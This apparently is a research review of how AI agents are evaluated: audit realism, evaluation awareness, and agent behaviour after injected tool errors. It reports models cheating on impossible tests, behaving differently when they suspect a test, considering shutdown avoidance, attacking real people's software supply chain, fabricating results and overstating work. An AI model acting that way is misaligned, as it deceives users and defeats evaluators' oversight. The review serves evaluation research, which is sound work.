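Kissane and colleagues also needed a measure of realism that didn't depend on what the target mentioned. Asking a model whether a transcript looked real was unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some records of real use as tests. They instead used a paired comparison, much as Williams and colleagues did to check their simulated tools. A model judge saw one transcript from an audit and one from real use and had to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which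 the judge mistook the audit for real use, so 50 percent means the judge couldn't tell them apart.

Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits of each of their five main scenarios. In these scenarios, the target had to fix a bug so that a set of tests would pass, but one test was impossible to pass and the user had forbidden any changes to the tests. The target could either report failure or cheat. The average realism win rate, the share of audits that fooled the judge, was 4.6 percent with the auditor's usual invented material and 32.8 percent with the real material.

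The extra realism made no significant difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The model may cheat equally often whether or not it suspects a test, or the audits may not have been realistic enough to matter, since a judge still identified two thirds of them. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested. Fifty audits per condition are also too few to detect a change of a few percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

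Real software helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that someone is about to shut it down and can prevent it, because the shutdown plot itself was implausible. The realism win rate stayed near zero when the auditor received only the real material. Rewriting the seed with more detail raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the real material to the detailed seed raised it only to 19.3 percent.

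Fifty percent may be an unfair target for such a scenario. When Kissane and colleagues gave their judge pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick the conversations about harmful requests as the tests. A real shutdown crisis might well look staged too. Evaluators would need records of real dangerous situations for comparison, and few exist.

Petri's third version borrows more from real deployments through an add-on called Dish. According to Anthropic, Dish runs the target with its real system prompt in the harness people actually use with it, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' responses. In trials on coding scenarios, Dish raised the realism win rate for all five models tested but had little effect on how often they mentioned being tested or how badly they behaved.

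The third version also separates the auditor and the target into components that users can modify independently. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies can regard Petri's results as neutral. Neutrality matters because Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the published results rank them against competitors' models.

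### Spending more computing power on realism

Real prompts and codebases give a one-time improvement in realism, and someone has to collect them for each kind of task. A newer method, critique refinement, uses extra computation instead. The auditor drafts its next message, and the target model criticises the draft's realism. The auditor then rewrites the message, and the target model picks the more realistic version. This process can repeat for several rounds, or several copies can run in parallel, with their winners compared in a knockout tournament.

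With two rounds in each of four parallel lines, the realism win rate roughly tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and rose considerably for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mentions of a test fell by about half. Each further step in the win rate requires several times as much computation as the previous one. Even the best combination, critique refinement with Dish, had a win rate below 50 percent.

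Evaluators can also use the same computing power to run longer audits. When researchers allowed the auditor 235 turns with rollback instead of 30, the worst branch of each audit contained more worrying behaviour than the polished audits did, but the audits were less realistic. More turns are therefore better for finding examples of misbehaviour in today's models. An evaluator who worries that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test has more reason to use the computing power to improve realism.

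Critique refinement also relies on the target model to report honestly what looks real. A model could approve messages it judges unconvincing so that it could keep recognising tests. Nobody has reported this, but the method offers little protection against it.

### What suspicion does to behaviour

These efforts haven't kept up with the newest models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) also covers this result. In an earlier study of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked to.

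A model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and even a model that concludes this may not change its behaviour. The 96 percent figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If a model had the same thought in most real conversations, it would be habitually suspicious, and the thought would be little evidence that it can recognise tests.

A rate this high does make it nearly useless to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, which is a common check. At 96 percent, only 20 of 500 runs would lack such a mention, and they would probably come from the least suspicious scenarios, which may also offer the weakest temptations.

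Anthropic looked for effects on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high means the reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema objects that the figure doesn't measure whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

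To test whether a model's beliefs about a scenario affect its behaviour, researchers can change those beliefs and leave the rest of the scenario alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line to the start of a task that invites cheating, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

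The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. But it suggests that a low cheating rate in obvious traps can be misleading. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw and seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

Suspicion can also make an agent look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an OpenAI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the evaluation's purpose.

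Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. These results make sense if an agent tries to do well at whatever it thinks the test measures. For example, an agent whose tool is blocked may look for a way around the block if it thinks the test measures persistence, or stop and ask if it thinks the test measures obedience.

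Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the effect for each model. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which removing evaluation awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and adding it led to less. With critique refinement, worrying behaviour rose slightly in the two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Applying the same correction for evaluation awareness to every model would shift some scores in the wrong direction.

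Bad behaviour is still informative when the model thinks nothing is real. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

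## What a failure after an injected error shows

An agent may fail after an injected error because it trusted a tool too readily, because it had no way of knowing that the tool was wrong, or because it would have failed the task even with working tools. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. To draw conclusions about the agent, an evaluator has to know which error the agent encountered, what it could see at the time, and how it performs without the error.

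### Nine errors on real files and databases

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests four agents in the RetryRealistic environment, released in November 2026. The agents work with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Some of the errors are real too. For example, to deny access to a file, the software removes the file's permissions before the run, so the operating system refuses the agent's request.

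RetryRealistic has 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative route to it. The error occurs the first time the agent makes a particular call. Retrying clears a brief error, such as a timeout, half the time, but never clears a lasting one, such as a missing file. Each of four agents made three attempts at every suitable combination of task and error, drawn from nine types of error, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

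A language model compared each final answer with the known answer. It counted a run as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result. In one fabrication, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

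The agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and fabricated in 6 to 26 percent. DeepSeek-V4 had the best rates on both measures, and Llama 3.1 8B had the worst. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9 versus 67.6 percent) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0 versus 5.5 percent). A company that looked only at correct answers would miss this difference in fabrication.

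The results also differed greatly between types of error:

| Injected error | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script failure | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
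| File not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents given partial data fabricated in 38.3 percent of runs. Agents refused access to a file failed honestly in 78.1 percent of runs and fabricated in 15.3 percent, a higher fabrication rate than for most other errors. Honest failure was so common after a refusal because the agents rarely found the right answer, not because they were unusually truthful.

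Kaynar and colleagues then varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the call and how persistent the error was the same. The agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with a message that the data was unavailable. The rate of honest failure hardly changed, but correct answers rose from 42.0 percent with partial data to 60.5 percent with the message. The message apparently prompted some agents to look for another route, whereas partial data gave them no reason to.

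### How far the choice of error sets the result

To compare the influence of the error type with that of the model, Kaynar and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in fabrication that each explains:

η² = variance between group averages / total variance

The error type explained 0.061 of the variance in fabrication, 1.6 times the 0.038 that the model explained. Both shares are small, partly because each run either is a fabrication or isn't. The four models' fabrication rates, from 5.5 to 25.9 percent, have a variance of about 0.0055. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs 17.3 percent of the time has a variance of 0.173 × 0.827 = 0.143, and 0.0055 / 0.143 is about 0.038. Even a large gap between models therefore leaves most of the variance unexplained. The variance that neither factor explains comes from differences between tasks, particular pairings of model and error, and chance.

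The finding that error type explains more of the variance than the model does also depends on the partial-data error. Without that error, the model would explain more. The fabrication rates for the other eight errors lie between 6 and 16 percent. Across those eight, DeepSeek-V4's rate falls to 1.6 percent, while the other three agents together still fabricate in 17.4 percent of runs.

The injected error was partial data in 324 of the 2,100 runs, and the overall fabrication rate was 17.3 percent. The same four agents would have had a rate of 13.5 percent with no partial data, and about 26 percent with partial data in half the runs. Because the evaluator's choice of errors largely determines the overall rate, reports should give results for each type of error.

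Whether an agent fails also depends on the rules of the test environment. RetryRealistic normally stops agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a refusal rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent. In AgentCheck, an agent that works around a denied permission fails, so the same action can count as a recovery in one library and a violation in another.

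### Retries and an added checker

In RetryRealistic, agents facing lasting errors fabricated less often when they had retried more. Those that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it at most once.

The lower fabrication rate in runs with more retries doesn't show that retrying makes an agent honest. Fabrication was most common when a tool returned partial data, and those runs had few retries because the call didn't visibly fail. When a tool refused access, the fabrication rate was between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent tried again.

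The agent received partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of them it repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the bad data the first time it sees it. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repetition helps. It would rarely help in this environment, because the tool returns the same kind of bad data again.

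Kaynar and colleagues also added a checker made up of a stronger language model and some program code. Once an error message appears, the model reviews each step and can send the agent advice. The code checks whether the main values in the final answer appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums, counts and averages. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the checker never acted because no error message had appeared. Recalculation couldn't catch the false revenue figure either, since $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received.

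An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7 percent but, like the checker, didn't help with partial data. A developer who tested either one only with timeouts and refusals would overestimate how well it works. Preventing the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted raised the fabrication rate to 25.6 percent and left the share of correct answers unchanged.

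### Whether the run would have failed anyway

The agents in RetryRealistic attempted every task, including any they would have failed even with working tools. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's failures may therefore not have been caused by the injected errors.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, separated the two by pairing each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and model. The error was one wrong value in the agent's first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. Of the 1,085 faulted runs, 74.5 percent ended in a wrong answer, but so did 52.4 percent of the clean runs. In 286 pairs only the faulted run was wrong, and in 47 pairs only the clean run was. The error can't have caused those 47 failures, so they give an idea of how many of the 286 are chance:

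(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 0.220

The injected error raised the failure rate by 22.0 percentage points. In pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 points.

Two of the seven models seemed almost unaffected by the injected errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave wrong answers in 94.9 percent of clean runs and 95.4 percent of faulted ones. It called no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was usually nothing to alter. GPT-4o-mini often made no valid tool call either. Gurram rightly doesn't count these results as robustness.

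One clean run per task isn't always enough for comparison. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Runs with an injected error ended in the same state as a clean run 59.6 percent of the time after a timeout, 59.2 percent after a renamed parameter and 60.4 percent after a wrong value. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9 percent. An evaluator who expected every faulted run to match its clean partner would have blamed each of the four errors for changing the result in about 40 to 60 percent of runs.

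### Silent errors and visible ones

Kraishan also measured how often agents treated a tool's response as a problem. They did so in 91.3 percent of runs with a visible error and 58.8 percent of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of runs in which the call had worked, so the 58.8 percent figure overstates how often the wrong value itself alerted them. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models that received it. Wrong values did little damage to the end states, but an agent can leave the database correct and still tell the user something false.

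The agents tested in AgentCheck also did by far their worst on silent data errors. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long plans with many tools, agents put the bad value from a silent failure into a later call in 42.2 percent of cases. They never did this with the error message from a visible failure.

In most such tests, agents encounter the error at different points, which makes their results hard to compare. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having every agent continue from the same record of a half-finished e-commerce task. The last response in the record was correct, an obvious failure, or plausible but wrong. Across 167 such starting points, the ten models succeeded in 72 to 83 percent of runs after a correct response, 51 to 56 percent after an obvious failure, and 28 to 40 percent after a plausible but wrong response.

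The models noticed the silent error in only 21 to 34 percent of runs, and they often failed even after noticing it. In the runs where they noticed it, agents that called the original tool again succeeded 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.7 percent for those that didn't. Some agents obtained the correct value and then replaced it with a guess. A developer needs to know whether an agent fails to notice the error, to look again or to use what it finds, because each failure needs a different fix. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues made three models ask themselves whether each result was trustworthy, the models noticed more errors and looked again more often, but their success rates improved only modestly.

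Zhang, Lin and colleagues left outdated values out of RITE because an agent can't recognise an old value without other evidence of what is current. If an agent repeats last month's price and nothing it can see contradicts that price, the failure reveals little about its judgement.

### What the agent could see, and when

SSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark that plants false statements in τ-bench tasks, records this for every run. In its false-confirmation scenarios, a tool reports a flight change that it never made, and the agent adopts the error if it tells the customer about the new flight. *RECEIPT* (2026) calls such a tool response a false return, and calls the agent's own mistaken claim to have finished a false success. To find out whether an agent adopted the error despite contrary evidence, He and colleagues define two events.

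The first is the arrival of valid counterevidence, at step T_E. This evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty response and describe the same reservation after the attempted change. The injection must not have altered this evidence, and it must be enough to contradict the report of success given what the agent already knows. Rereading the reservation after the attempt meets these conditions. A copy from before the attempt doesn't, and neither does a suspicion the agent expresses without checking the reservation.

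The other event is the first use of the affected fact, at step T_S. A use is any message, tool call or handoff that depends on whether the flight has changed, whether the agent gets this right or wrong. Telling the customer about the new flight is a use, but rereading the reservation to check it isn't. There are three possible orders:

- T_E < T_S: the agent sees the unchanged reservation before it relies on the change.
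- T_S < T_E: the agent tells the customer about the change and sees the unchanged reservation afterwards.
- T_E = ∞: the agent never sees the unchanged reservation.

The first case is the only one in which adopting the error can show that the agent disregarded contrary evidence. In the third, the evidence was still available. He and colleagues included a scenario only after finding a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would reveal the error in time.

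With five models, they obtained 141 usable runs of the false confirmation:

| Counterevidence | Runs | Adopted the error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| After first use | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Never seen | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| All runs | 141 | 101 | 72% |

Agents adopted the injected change in 72 percent of runs, but in 84 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen no valid counterevidence when it first relied on the change. The rate at which agents ignored evidence was 17 out of 57, or 30 percent.

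The models differed more in when they reread the reservation than the overall rate suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and adopted the error in all 30 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra also adopted the error in all 25 of its runs, but reread the reservation after its first claim in 20 of them. DeepSeek Flash provides the clearest evidence of a model disregarding what it read, because it saw the unchanged reservation in time in 25 of 30 runs and still adopted the error in at least 13 of those 25.

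Late evidence was still useful, since the agent had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end of 26 of the 27 runs where it saw the evidence late. In the 17 runs where it had seen the evidence in time but adopted the error anyway, it still endorsed the claim at the end of 14. He et al. distinguish between preventing an error, correcting the claim later and repairing its effects. For example, correcting a message to a customer doesn't necessarily undo what the customer did in the meantime.

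#### Removing the cue to look again

Whether an agent rereads the reservation also depends on the tools and instructions it receives. He and colleagues tested four of the models without a cue that had encouraged them to reread it. The agent reread the reservation in 18 of 115 matched runs, down from 61, and did so before first use in none, down from 54. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

The models, tasks and injected error were the same in both versions. An evaluator who used only the version without the cue might conclude that these models always believe a false confirmation. He et al. do not attribute the whole rise in adoption to the missing evidence, since removing the cue may affect an agent in other ways. But the result shows that an agent's trust in a false confirmation depends on the interface as well as the model.

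#### When the evidence is in the same response

For two other errors, the agent receives the counterevidence together with the false statement. One error moves the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight. The agent can see the impossible order as soon as it reads the reservation, yet it adopted the false date in all 149 runs. The other error changes the stated payment type but leaves a payment identifier that contradicts it, and the agent adopted that error in 89 of 150 runs.

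The results with the false return date are much stronger evidence of careless reading than DeepSeek V4 Pro's results with the false confirmation, although the adoption rate is 100 percent in both.

### Whether trusting the tool was a mistake

An agent's belief in a false confirmation is defensible. In SSCBench, the tool's description states that a success message means the change has been saved. A human clerk who received such a confirmation wouldn't normally reopen the record. The test also makes the tool fail every time, whereas a real booking system might fail once in 100,000 calls.

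The problem with this defence is that the agent decides what it reads. If missing evidence always excused an agent, it could avoid blame by never checking anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no recorded cases of adopting the injected error despite timely evidence, because it never obtained timely evidence. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that search documents, between failing to inspect the evidence and answering wrongly after reading it. Both are failures, and if a measure counts only one of them, an agent can score better by committing the other.

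Whether the agent should have looked depends on what a check costs and what it might prevent. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) has a formal model of this choice. Suppose a confirmation is false with probability p, and acting on a false one costs L. A check costs c and is always right, and if it reveals a problem, the agent passes the case to a person at a cost of K. Without the check the expected loss is pL, and with it the expected loss is c + pK. The check is worthwhile if

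c < p × (L − K)

If 1 percent of confirmations are false, a wrong flight costs $200, and a person's help after a check finds the error costs $10, the agent should spend up to $1.90 on each check. One extra look-up costs far less. If only one confirmation in 100,000 is false, the limit is about a fifth of a cent, and skipping the check may be sensible. An injected error can't show how often confirmations are false, so the evaluator needs logs to decide whether the agent was careless or unlucky.

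Checking clearly helps in some settings. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents whose past experience with a tool had gone out of date. The agent failed in 183 of the 184 runs where it used the tool in the old way and didn't read back the result. It succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs where it did read back the result. The agents chose whether to check, so other differences may have contributed, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

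A scenario's tool descriptions also have to make clear whether "success" means that a request was accepted or that it was carried out. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a coating machine, where success means only that the control software has accepted a request. In one case the software accepted a command and discarded it, so a power supply stayed off while the caller treated it as on. An agent that knows how this interface works should always check the machine's state after a request.

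#### Checks that mislead

Rereading a record in a live system doesn't always show whether a change succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that many cloud databases take time to show a change everywhere. An agent that rereads a reservation immediately may see the old flight even though the change succeeded, and then repeat the request unnecessarily. In such a system, an early reread isn't valid evidence that the change failed, and an agent that trusts the confirmation may be right.

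An agent may also fail because the source it checks is wrong. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, changed tool responses in data-analysis tasks, repeatedly in some experiments. They found 101 runs in which an agent made a relevant check after the error and still gave the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. It would be wrong to blame these agents for not checking.

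#### What the model already knows

An agent may not need a second look-up if its model can already answer the question correctly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, therefore separately measured how often models adopted false answers to questions they had answered correctly without tools. When given plausible but false search results, 14 models adopted the false answer 68.0 percent of the time overall and 56.4 percent of the time on questions they had got right. For example, all the models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results.

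The same test is less convincing for arithmetic, where models replaced a correct answer with a false result from a code tool 33.5 percent of the time. A working code tool is normally more reliable than a model's own calculation, so deferring to it is usually a good policy.

Failing to tell the user about a known conflict is harder to defend. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96 percent of the time. Yet across search and arithmetic, only 4.2 percent of the final answers that adopted a false result warned the user. Yang and colleagues had to read the reasoning as well as the answers to establish this.

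Some agents may also give a wrong answer because the task seems to require an answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on well-formed API responses that contained wrong numbers. With a warning attached to the API response, 70.1 percent of the agents' answers were still wrong. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share fell to 18.2 percent, although results varied widely between models. Without the warning, permission to decline made no difference. An evaluator testing whether agents recognise bad data should tell them that they may decline to answer.

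### What to report about a faulted run

A report should begin with how many of the planned errors occurred. In RetryRealistic, the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs. In another 84, the partial-data error occurred but changed nothing, for example because the response had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues report both numbers and keep all the runs in their results.

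This could make a large difference for partial data. Of the 324 planned runs, 17 never reached the error and 84 received unchanged data, so only 223 received incomplete data. The 124 fabrications give a rate of 38 percent across all planned runs. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs with incomplete data, the rate among those runs was 56 percent.

Kraishan excluded the runs in which the injected error never occurred, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Timeouts occurred in 99 percent of the runs planned for them, but missing-tool errors occurred in only 71 percent, because they occurred only if the agent called that particular tool. Tao and Yin offer a good compromise by calculating the success rate from all runs and the adoption rate only from runs in which an error reached the agent. They also report how often that happened.

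Even an error that reaches the agent may not change the outcome of the task. In RITE, a language model judged that 146 of the 167 wrong values would change it. One of the other 21 changed an average viewing time, but the two values, 64 and 77 seconds, were both above the 60-second threshold that decided the result. An agent that repeats such a number has made a mistake, but a test of the final decision won't detect it.

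For each type of error, a report should therefore state:

- how the same agent did on the same tasks without the error, preferably over several clean runs
- how many runs were planned, in how many the error reached the agent, and in how many it could change the outcome
- how long the error lasted, and whether a repeated call or another tool could reveal the truth
- how many agents saw valid counterevidence before first use, after it or never, with the number of adoptions in each group
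- whether the agent later corrected its claim, and whether it repaired any effects

Each rate must be reported with the number of runs behind it. GPT-5.6 Terra adopted the false confirmation in both runs where it saw the evidence in time, but two runs are far too few to support a rate of 100 percent. The entry for DeepSeek V4 Pro should read "no such runs", because a zero would look like a perfect score.

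## Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

A report with all of those entries can still describe errors that never happen outside the test. Evaluators who inject errors usually hope for at least one of three kinds of resemblance. The first is that a reader of the trajectory couldn't tell injected errors from natural ones. The second is that each type of error, such as timeouts or outdated prices, makes up the same share of errors as in real use. The third is that agents rank in the same order on both, so that the agent that copes best with injected errors also copes best with natural ones.

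These claims are easy to confuse, but any one can be true without the others. If an evaluator copies real timeouts exactly and injects nothing else, the errors look natural but don't occur in natural proportions. A real shop wouldn't return a price of $999,999 for a pair of socks, but that error might still separate agents that check prices from agents that don't.

### Artificial bugs in ordinary software

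Software testers had this argument long before anyone built agents. In mutation testing, which goes back to the 1970s, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. It then runs the program's tests on every copy. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over $100, and the tool changes "more than 100" to "100 or more". A test with an order of $150 gives the same result either way, but a test with an order of exactly $100 exposes the change. The tests' score is the share of mutants they expose:

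mutation score = exposed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants always produce the same output as the original program, so no test can expose them.

Real bugs are often bigger than one wrong comparison. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains that mutation testing therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their mistakes tend to be small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to expose small mistakes will also expose more complicated ones.

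In 2005 James Andrews and colleagues compared how well the same tests exposed mutants, real bugs and hand-planted bugs. Carefully chosen mutants were a good guide to how the tests would do on real bugs. The hand-planted bugs were harder to expose than the real ones, so using them made the tests look worse than they were. In 2014 René Just and colleagues studied 357 real bugs from five Java programs and found that tests exposing more mutants also exposed more real bugs, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran. Common kinds of mutants were coupled to 73 percent of the real bugs but didn't represent the rest.

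Whether mutants are good enough also depends on their use. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), which is about deciding which tests to run first, cites a study by Patterson and colleagues that found mutants may be a poor substitute for real bugs for this task. One possible reason is that tools scatter mutants evenly through a program, while real bugs cluster. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as valid in many settings but warns that they may include too many simple arithmetic or logic errors and too few flawed algorithms.

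For agents, coupling would mean that an agent that handles the planted errors also handles the natural ones. To check this, an evaluator needs natural errors that can be reproduced on demand, and these are scarce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce real faults in deep-learning software that succeeded for only 52 percent of them, even though other researchers had already collected and curated the faults.

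### Synthetic failures that look real

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of how injected and natural errors look. They started with runs in which a team of agents had solved its task. A language model then introduced errors by rewriting what an agent read or replacing what it wrote, following instructions for one of the fourteen failure modes in MAST. They kept only the runs in which the team then failed, which left 9,533 from six multi-agent systems.

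They compared a sample of these with two collections of natural failures. After removing giveaways such as timestamps and file paths, they turned each trajectory into an embedding and calculated how well the synthetic and real ones separate. The measure is the silhouette score, which for one trajectory is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance to trajectories in the same group, and b is the average distance to those in the other group. The average of s, which is near 1 if the groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap, was 0.11. The centre of the synthetic group was 0.521 from the centre of one real collection and 0.398 from the centre of the other, and the centres of the two real collections were 0.490 apart.

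By this measure, synthetic failures differ from real ones about as much as collections of real failures differ from each other. But the embedding of a whole trajectory probably reflects its subject and style more than its mistakes. If an agent gets one digit of a sum wrong, the embedding hardly changes. Successful runs might overlap with the real failures as much as the synthetic failures do, in which case the overlap would be weak evidence that the errors are alike.

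The manipulator's instructions also give some reason for doubt. In the instructions for the failure mode where an agent ignores its teammates, the agent "MUST be arrogant and refuse all collaboration". Three experts labelled 100 of the failed runs without seeing the intended labels, and agreed with those labels (kappa 0.81) almost as well as with each other (0.85). This agreement is good evidence that the labels are right, but weaker evidence that the errors are realistic, because exaggerated errors are also easy to label.

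Kong and colleagues trained models to diagnose failures using their synthetic runs. With more training, scores on synthetic test runs kept rising, but scores on natural failures peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. They concluded that the models had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data.

### Marks that an injection leaves behind

A planted error can look natural on average and still carry a mark that gives it away. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, built a benchmark for auditors, which are methods that look for faults in an agent's configuration or trajectory. Since labelled examples of some faults are rare, they planted faults in the records of real runs. They counted an injection as admissible evidence only if it passed five tests:

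1. The fault corresponds to a documented failure mode.
2. No trivial rule based on how the data was constructed can find it.
3. Runs with and without the fault have comparable distributions.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues' own data failed this test. The first version used records of coding agents, which link each step to the earlier events it depended on. If an agent edited a file at steps 3 and 7, then read it at step 9, the record links step 9 to step 7. To plant an outdated read, Zhao and colleagues changed the link to point to step 3. This broke a fixed pattern that links follow in clean records. A rule based only on that pattern identified the altered links perfectly, so detecting them required no understanding of what the agent was doing.

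For the second version, Zhao and colleagues changed a value in the record of a τ-bench run and rebuilt the links from the values, which removed the mark. Simple checks no longer found the planted faults, but Zhao and colleagues hadn't shown that those checks could find a mark if there was one, so they left the second test undecided. The first and third tests are also undecided. Only 6 of the 660 runs had a suitable place to plant an outdated read, compared with 614 for a missing dependency. Both versions passed the fourth test, and neither has yet passed the fifth. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't count the results on planted faults as evidence about auditors.

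They found a separate leak in another part of the benchmark, where auditors look for tools an agent was given but doesn't need. In one of the six sources, the needed tool always came first in the list, so flagging every tool except the first found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. A language model acting as auditor scored 0.990 out of 1 on that source, but only 0.362 to 0.744 on the three sources where other models had supplied the labels. The model could have scored 0.990 either by understanding the tools or by noticing their order.

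An agent under test could also exploit signs that an error was planted. If every real price in a shop ends in 99 cents and the planted one is a round number, the agent may become suspicious for a reason that won't help it once deployed. MCP-Injector, a tool that plants errors in tool responses, labels each altered response so that logging software can separate it from real failures. The label is useful to the evaluator, who has to keep it hidden from the agent.

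### Exact copies of a model's mistakes

A training experiment suggests that a model may treat planted errors differently from natural ones even when the two match character for character. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models to catch their own mistakes by training them on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the solutions, and followed each error with an admission of the mistake and then the correct step.

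To make its injected errors realistic, one study examined the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions alone, such as forgetting to carry a one, and used a program to imitate them. To check the imitation, the study collected 100 faulty multiplications from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for each one, at the point where the model had gone wrong. These included an exact copy of the model's own error in 95 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

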